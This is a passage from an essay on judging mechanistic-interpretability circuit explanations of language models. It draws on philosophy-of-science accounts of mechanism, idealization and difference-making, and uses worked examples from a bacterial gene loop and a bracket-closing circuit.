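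Small unexplained terms cause a similar problem. The main pattern in the head's attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so describing the scores by this pattern alone loses very little. But the scores are a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

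For example, suppose a network scores the right answer 3.0 higher than any other, and 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower that margin by 0.05. If their signs are random, their total is typically around 0.5 in size, too small to change the answer. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a total of −5.0, so it can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case.

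*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations found by any method, because the bound reflects an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects its simplicity. Both measures are needed, since the longest proof in the table has the best bound but requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description better. But their networks lacked MLPs and layer normalization, and a guarantee for a large language model would have to cover far more unexplained terms.

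### What to report beside the percentage

For the invented circuit that scored 92%, a reader would need at least the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 nats, with everything the circuit is meant to explain set to zero |
| Absolute gap | 0.4 nats per token, from 3.0 to 3.4 |
| Spread over inputs | No gap on 95% of tokens, 8 nats on the other 5% |
| Test distribution | News articles, none of them used to find the circuit |

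A second baseline that ignores the input, such as one that always predicts tokens at their overall frequencies, would show whether the circuit has any predictive skill. The researcher should include a few of the worst inputs alongside the spread, because they can suggest which part is missing. If the researcher also wants to use the circuit on text unlike news articles, that text needs its own row of results.

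## Judging whether the remaining diagram explains the behavior

You can't tell from the loss alone whether a diagram explains anything. A diagram with a single box labeled "GPT-2 small" has no unexplained loss, because running everything in the box means running the whole model, but nobody would call it an explanation. A circuit with a large loss might still explain one behavior well if the loss comes from text unrelated to that behavior. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for what counts as an explanation, and they disagree most about how much detail one needs.

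### Whether more detail explains more

Machamer, Darden and Craver wrote that a mechanism schema yields an explanation once someone fills in its details. Levy and Bechtel take this to mean that the schema explains nothing by itself. If that were right, the best explanation of GPT-2 small might be the full list of its more than 100 million weights, even though nobody can understand the model by reading that list.

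Craver rejects that conclusion. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies holding that more details are always better, and points out that he had already acknowledged that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy. He also accepts that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to omit details. But this leaves open whether the complete explanation would still explain more.

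In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan replied to the critics that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. Suppose an attention head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2.0 each. The head is irrelevant to why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but relevant to why it prefers "Mary" to "them". A circuit without this head could be complete for the first contrast and incomplete for the second.

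This standard suits circuit research, where the logit difference is already a contrast. But it doesn't settle how much low-level detail an explanation should include. If a head's output is relevant, then presumably so are the multiplications that produce it and the chip voltages that carry them out.

Boone and Piccinini (2016) offer a reason to stop earlier. In *Mechanistic Abstraction*, they argue that even an ideally complete explanation usually involves abstraction, because some abstractions pick out the components, causal powers and relations that produce a suitably general phenomenon. Their argument applies to GPT-2 small, which gives practically the same answers on chips from different makers, so the voltages in one kind of chip can't explain its answers on all of them.

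Leaving out a condition can also make a claim more informative. "Any model with these connections prefers 'Mary'" covers more models than the same claim restricted to models with these exact weights, so if it is true, it rules out more possibilities.

### A delay made by three genes

Levy and Bechtel argue that a pattern of connections can explain a behavior even if the description leaves out what the connected parts are. Their example is the coherent feed-forward loop, which is common in the gene networks of bacteria. Gene X activates gene Y, and gene Z works as an AND gate that switches on only when the proteins of both X and Y are active.

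When a signal activates X's protein, the cell starts making Y's protein, but Z stays off until enough of Y's protein has built up. When the signal stops, X's protein becomes inactive and Z switches off at once, however much of Y's protein is left. The loop therefore delays Z's switching on but not its switching off, and Z doesn't respond to short signals.

In the bacterium *E. coli*, a loop of this kind controls the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. X is the gene for a protein that becomes active when glucose, which the bacterium uses first, runs short. Y's protein activates the digestive genes only if arabinose is present. Uri Alon's group measured a delay of about 20 minutes in the digestive genes' response after switching the signal to X on, and none after switching it off. A brief dip in glucose therefore doesn't cause the cell to make enzymes it won't need.

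The delay follows from how Y's protein accumulates. If the cell makes it at a constant rate and loses a fraction α of it per minute, then after *t* minutes

amount of Y = maximum × (1 − e^(−αt))

and Z switches on when this amount reaches a threshold K, which takes

delay = (1/α) × ln( maximum / (maximum − K) )

Suppose the threshold is half the maximum and α is 0.02. The delay is then about 35 minutes. After a 10-minute signal, Y's protein has reached only 18% of its maximum, so Z never switches on. Changing the parts and changing the connections have different effects:

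| Change to the loop | Delay when the signal starts | Delay when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 minutes | None |
| Cell makes and loses Y's protein twice as fast | 17 minutes | None |
| Threshold at 80% of the maximum | 80 minutes | None |
| No connection from X to Z, so Z follows Y alone | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| No connection from Y to Z, so Z follows X alone | None | None |
| Either X or Y is enough to activate Z | None | 35 minutes |

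Replacing the parts changes the length of the delay, but it still occurs only when the signal starts. Changing how the parts are connected removes the delay or adds a second one. Explaining why the delay occurs only when the signal starts therefore requires knowing the connections, but not which genes are involved.

But the last row of the table shows that arrows alone aren't enough. That loop has the same three arrows as the original, but the delay has moved from the start of the signal to the end because Z now works as an OR gate. A reader also has to know how Z combines its inputs, and most circuit diagrams of language models don't show this. Chen and colleagues sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which would supply part of this information.

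Levy and Bechtel admit that the all-or-nothing gate is an idealization, since a real gene responds gradually to the amount of protein. If Z's activity rises gradually with Y's protein, the response has no sharp start and the 35-minute delay is no longer exact. But Z still needs X's protein, so it still stops at once when the signal does. The idealization therefore makes the length of the delay inexact without undermining the explanation of why only the start is delayed.

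Craver and Kaplan could accept almost all of this. Which genes are involved doesn't matter to why there is a delay at all, but the rate of loss does matter to why the delay lasts 35 minutes rather than 17. Levy and Bechtel seem right that the pattern explains the behavior, provided someone has shown that the system has that pattern, which took experiments in *E. coli*. A researcher who draws a plausible pattern for closing a bracket still has to show that the model uses it.

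### What makes a difference

Strevens gives a more exact test of relevance, which Rice reports in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. A factor makes a difference to a behavior if removing it from the correct causal model leaves a model that no longer entails the behavior. The explanation consists of these difference-makers, and idealizations may misdescribe only the other factors.

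When we remove a factor from a description, we delete the statement about it without claiming that the factor is absent. In the invented model, three heads supply 3.0 of the logit difference and fifty others supply 0.02 each. If we delete everything about the fifty, the remaining statement, "Three heads supply 3.0", doesn't entail that the model prefers "Mary", because the other heads might supply −5.0. We can restore the entailment by adding "The other heads supply more than −3.0 in total", without giving their exact values.

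An ordinary ablation is a weaker test, because setting the fifty heads to zero shows only that the preference survives at that one value. The adversarial test by Bushnaq and colleagues is closer to Strevens's standard, because the output has to stay the same when the dropped parts run at any strength within a range. If a circuit passes only the simplest version of their test, its success depends on the extra premise that all the other parts are off, which is false in the real network.

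Rice also quotes a more lenient standard from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted value much. Correcting the idealization in a circuit means switching the dropped parts back on, which changes the prediction by the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's. Faithfulness scores therefore measure how harmless the omissions are by Elgin and Sober's standard, so a faithful circuit can still leave out parts that Strevens would count as difference-makers.

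### When the false parts do some of the work

All these accounts face Rice's objection that many good models don't divide into accurate and inaccurate parts. For example, physicists study fluid flow with a lattice gas, in which points move along a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When points meet at a node and their momentum sums to zero, they collide and turn by 60 degrees. The model reproduces many large-scale patterns of real fluids, although no part of it accurately represents a fluid's components, which aren't points and don't move on a grid.

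Rice's other example concerns phase transitions, such as a liquid turning into a gas. Physicists often assume the system has infinitely many particles, because their equations have no sharp transition for any finite number. This assumption misrepresents the process that produces the transition, but physicists need it because it lets them apply a mathematical technique that shows which physical details don't affect the large-scale behavior.

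The six-part graph for "her" has the same problem on a small scale. Its high score depends on switching off whatever promotes the competing words, so one can't claim both that the six parts are accurate and that the switching-off is harmless.

But circuit researchers can test whether an idealization is separable in this sense, while nobody can build a fluid with infinitely many particles. They can vary the strength of the dropped parts and check whether the circuit's prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same over a wide range of strengths, the standard account is good enough for that circuit.

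Rice justifies inseparable distortions by appealing to universality, the fact that systems with very different components can show the same large-scale behavior. A false model can then help explain the behavior if it belongs to the same class as the real systems. Universality might one day help explain why networks with different weights all learn to close brackets. But it would be a poor defense of an inaccurate circuit diagram for one network, because the diagram is supposed to show the steps that particular network takes.

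A related objection is that biologists often idealize the difference-makers themselves, and that mechanistic accounts of explanation can't accommodate this. Zach (2022), in *Revisiting abstraction and idealization*, replies that the objection depends on using the concepts involved inconsistently. The three-gene loop shows how easily that can happen. Z's response to its inputs makes a difference to the delay, and the AND gate misdescribes that response. However, the delay is one-sided because Z needs both proteins, and the gate describes this correctly. The model therefore idealizes a difference-maker if one counts the entire response curve, but not if one counts only the need for both proteins. Anyone who raises the objection should specify the factor and the behavior it is supposed to affect.

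### Whether the boxes are the right ones

A diagram can explain very little even if all its causal claims are true. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall imagines a model that cuts a neuron into quarters. A neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. She calls this a carving error. She also describes a model that cites a vibration of the cell membrane that accompanies the process without contributing to it (a causation error) and one that describes every atom (a zooming error). She argues that the standards proposed by mechanists don't yet rule out such models.

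All three errors have equivalents in circuit research. A feature might be active whenever a bracket is open but have no effect on anything later. Listing it as a step would be a causation error, which ablation could reveal. Listing every multiplication in the network would be a zooming error. Drawing the four-layer language model of Bushnaq and colleagues with one box per layer would be a carving error, much like the quartered neuron. Tests of faithfulness can't detect this error because the four boxes contain the entire network, so there is nothing outside them to override.

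Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest further criteria in *Evaluating Explanations*, some of which would count against the four boxes. One is precision, which is how much an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few possible outcomes. The four-box drawing is compatible with almost any output, so it has hardly any precision. Another is fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to data its author didn't have. A third is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than each one separately.

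One paper rates circuit methods well on accuracy but poorly on fruitfulness, unification and general laws. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time and give no credit when circuits for related tasks share parts. The ratings are the paper's own judgments of what each method takes into account, so a particular circuit could do better or worse.

Their accuracy criterion is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, so it depends on what counts as data. If the only observation is that "her" comes next, the six-part circuit is more accurate than the network, because it gives "her" a probability of 0.895 and the network gives it 0.586. If the data are the network's probabilities, the circuit is less accurate than the network.

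Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. In their version, no small edit to an explanation should raise

log(accuracy) − complexity

This is a sensible way to exclude arbitrary additions, but it helps less in choosing between circuits. When Bushnaq and colleagues prune a graph, they minimize the loss on the correct token plus a penalty for the parts they keep, which is nearly the same quantity with its sign reversed. Their 14-part and 158-part graphs for the bracket should therefore both be roughly hard to vary, each under its own settings. A researcher choosing between them must decide how the dropped parts may behave and how much complexity each additional part adds.

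### Useful falsehoods in explanations of AI

People have had the same argument about other methods of explaining AI systems, many of which approximate a complicated model with a simple one. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong in places, since a perfectly accurate one would be equivalent to the original model. She recommended making high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start.

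The philosopher Will Fleisher answers a version of this objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). In that version, such methods only produce rationalizations, because the approximating system works differently from the original. Fleisher argues that we should treat these approximations as idealized scientific models, which can help people understand their subjects even though they misrepresent them. His defense would apply equally to transcoders.

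Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but she doesn't think calling a falsehood an idealization justifies it. She proposes evaluating whether a method's distortions work like successful idealizations in the natural sciences or make the explanation deceptive. She judges that leading methods of two kinds fail this test: those that score the importance of each input feature, and those that explain a decision by how a different input would have changed it.

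Sullivan's position is the better guide for circuits, because Fleisher's argument shows only that a false diagram *can* give understanding. The 14-part graph for the bracket would be useful if captioned "Strongest path to '>'", but the caption "How the model closes an angle bracket" would make it misleading, even if its authors didn't intend to deceive.

### Why ">" and not another token

Explaining the bracket model's output can mean answering at least three different questions. Someone may want to know why the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" rather than another token, why the probability of ">" is 0.547, or what the model would do if the prompt or the weights changed. A detail that is irrelevant to one of these questions can be essential to another.

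The choice between ">" and ")" depends heavily on attention in layer 2. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents that write this attention's output at "v", and the full model then gave these probabilities:

| Next token | Full model | Without the output of layer-2 attention at "v" |
|---|---|---|
| ">" | 0.547 | 0.020 |
| ")" | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| "]" | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| ");" | 0.004 | 0.052 |
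| All four | 0.645 | 0.426 |

The odds of ">" over ")" went from about 7 to 1 in favor to 14 to 1 against, while the combined probability of the four tokens fell by only a third. Layer-2 attention therefore largely determines which closing symbol the model predicts, and has less effect on whether it predicts one at all.

Removing the corresponding output in layer 1 had a different effect. The most likely token was then an end-of-document marker, with a probability of only 0.056, so no closing symbol was above that. The model no longer seemed to predict a bracket, which might mean that layer 1 passes later layers the information that something is open, as the researchers' graph suggests. But general damage to the model's activity could also produce such flat probabilities.

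For example, one output subcomponent of attention in layer 3 seems to act as a constant, and removing it ruins the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly sets the usual size of the activity that later parts receive. If they are right, it is a difference-maker for almost any behavior, like oxygen for any fire, and has no special connection to brackets. Craver and Kaplan's contrasts help here, because a subcomponent that acts the same whether the model is about to output ">" or ")" can't explain why it outputs one rather than the other.

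A diagram that explains the choice of token can omit the rest of layer 3's attention. Removing all its other output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498, which almost certainly leaves ">" as the most likely token. The diagram can also omit the exact strength of each arrow and parts that raise all closing symbols equally. The 14-part graph partly explains the choice of token, because it includes the two MLP subcomponents whose removal shifts probability from ">" to other closing symbols.

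### Why 0.547

Explaining the probability of ">" takes much more than explaining the choice of token. The probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so anything that raises or lowers them is relevant. The missing 0.05 from layer 3, which did not change the choice of token, is a 9% error when explaining the probability.

Because the researchers pruned only for a high probability of ">", their graphs can lack parts that lower that probability. With everything else switched off, the 158-part graph gives ">" a probability of about 1.000, so it explains why ">" is likely but not why its probability is only 0.547.

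Part of the number is easy to account for if we convert probabilities to log odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ). If a part only adds to the logit of ">", removing it lowers the log odds by exactly the amount it added. The two MLP subcomponents come close to this:

| Removed from the full model | Probability of ">" | Log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 | |
| The layer-3 subcomponent | 0.158 | −1.67 | −1.86 |
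| The layer-2 subcomponent | 0.243 | −1.14 | −1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 | −3.22 |

The separate changes add up to −3.18, almost the same as the measured −3.22. This is slightly surprising because, according to the graph, the layer-2 subcomponent also feeds the layer-3 one, so their effects should overlap somewhat. Perhaps the overlap is small on this prompt, or something else compensates for it.

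A diagram could therefore have one box for each of these subcomponents and another labeled "everything else, −3.03". This would be accurate, because the numbers add up to 0.15, close to the model's actual log odds of 0.19. But most of the explanation would be missing. The last box contains whatever supports the competing tokens, along with all the smaller contributions to ">", and someone would have to analyze its contents to explain why its total isn't −2 or −4.

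### What would happen if something changed

The diagram also has to support predictions about cases the researchers didn't use to make it. In the bracket prompt, the model's most likely token after "u" is already ">", but with a probability of only 0.119. It doesn't predict a closing bracket after the comma, but does again after "v".

The path in the 14-part graph carries information about "<" through layer-2 attention to the MLPs, but it does not explain this interruption. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model detects from the comma that the expression is incomplete, and that the longer text after "v" makes a mathematical context clearer. Both are plausible. Replacing the comma with other symbols, or adding mathematical text before the bracket, would help test them.

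The researchers built a separate graph for the prediction after "u". It has 162 subcomponents and a similar structure, but it lacks the other graph's attention subcomponents that are active on "u" and the comma. Each graph describes only one position, so together they don't yet give a rule for when the model closes a bracket.

Small circuits can generalize well to one changed word and badly to another. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost" also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", with the same probability of 0.895. That probability falls to 0.275 when the parts outside the circuit run at random strengths. A corresponding six-part circuit for "The prince lost" correctly predicts "his", but unlike the full model, it also predicts "his" on the princess prompt. The parts in its main path respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. The researchers think this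 suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something in the text contradicts it. Testing the circuit only on the prince prompt would not have revealed this.

Predicting the effects of edits is harder still. The 14-part graph wrongly implies that removing layer-1 attention does no harm. The 158-part graph does better on that edit. But to predict the effects of larger changes, a researcher would also need to know how each part responds to new inputs, just as predicting the behavior of the three-gene loop requires knowing whether Z is an AND gate or an OR gate.

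Knowing when one part of a model is active and what it outputs can sometimes be enough to make a successful prediction about an edit, even without a complete circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the same model that responds to the first character of a text emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output to strongly promote the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit made "o" more probable, but it also affected other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked an easy case, since only a few subcomponents seemed to deal exclusively with emoticons.

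### What the bracket diagram can leave out

Whether an omission is harmless varies by question:

| Left out of the diagram | Why ">" rather than another token? | Why 0.547? | What if the prompt or weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-3 attention, except its constant part | Harmless | Harmful, by about 0.05 | Unknown |
| Layer-1 attention | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Parts that support or suppress competing tokens | Harmless, unless the caption calls them irrelevant | Harmful | Harmful if the change lets a competitor win |
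| How each part would respond to other inputs | Harmless | Harmless if the recorded values are shown | Harmful |

The four questions about each removal have fairly clear answers for this circuit:

| Removal or change | Omitted or misdescribed | Known | Purpose | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that appear only in the 158-part graph | Omitted, if the caption says "strongest path" | Yes | A readable graph | Fully; the researchers also published the larger graph |
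| Everything outside the 14 parts switched off | Misdescribed | Yes | To see whether the 14 parts suffice | Fully; under adversarial strengths, the graph failed |
| Probabilities of all tokens except ">" | Omitted | Yes | To isolate one prediction | By pruning against all the output probabilities |
| How each part responds to its inputs | Omitted | Yes | One number per arrow | Partly; the researchers have begun to study this in the MLPs |
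| What one of the layer-1 output subcomponents detects | Omitted | Yes | None; the researchers couldn't work it out | Not until someone does |
| Automatic label of a layer-3 subcomponent that is also slightly active outside mathematical notation | Misdescribed | Only after a check | None | By correcting the label |

The last row started as a mistake. The researchers noticed it because they compared the label with text on which the subcomponent was active. Neither a faithfulness score nor an adversarial test would have required that comparison.
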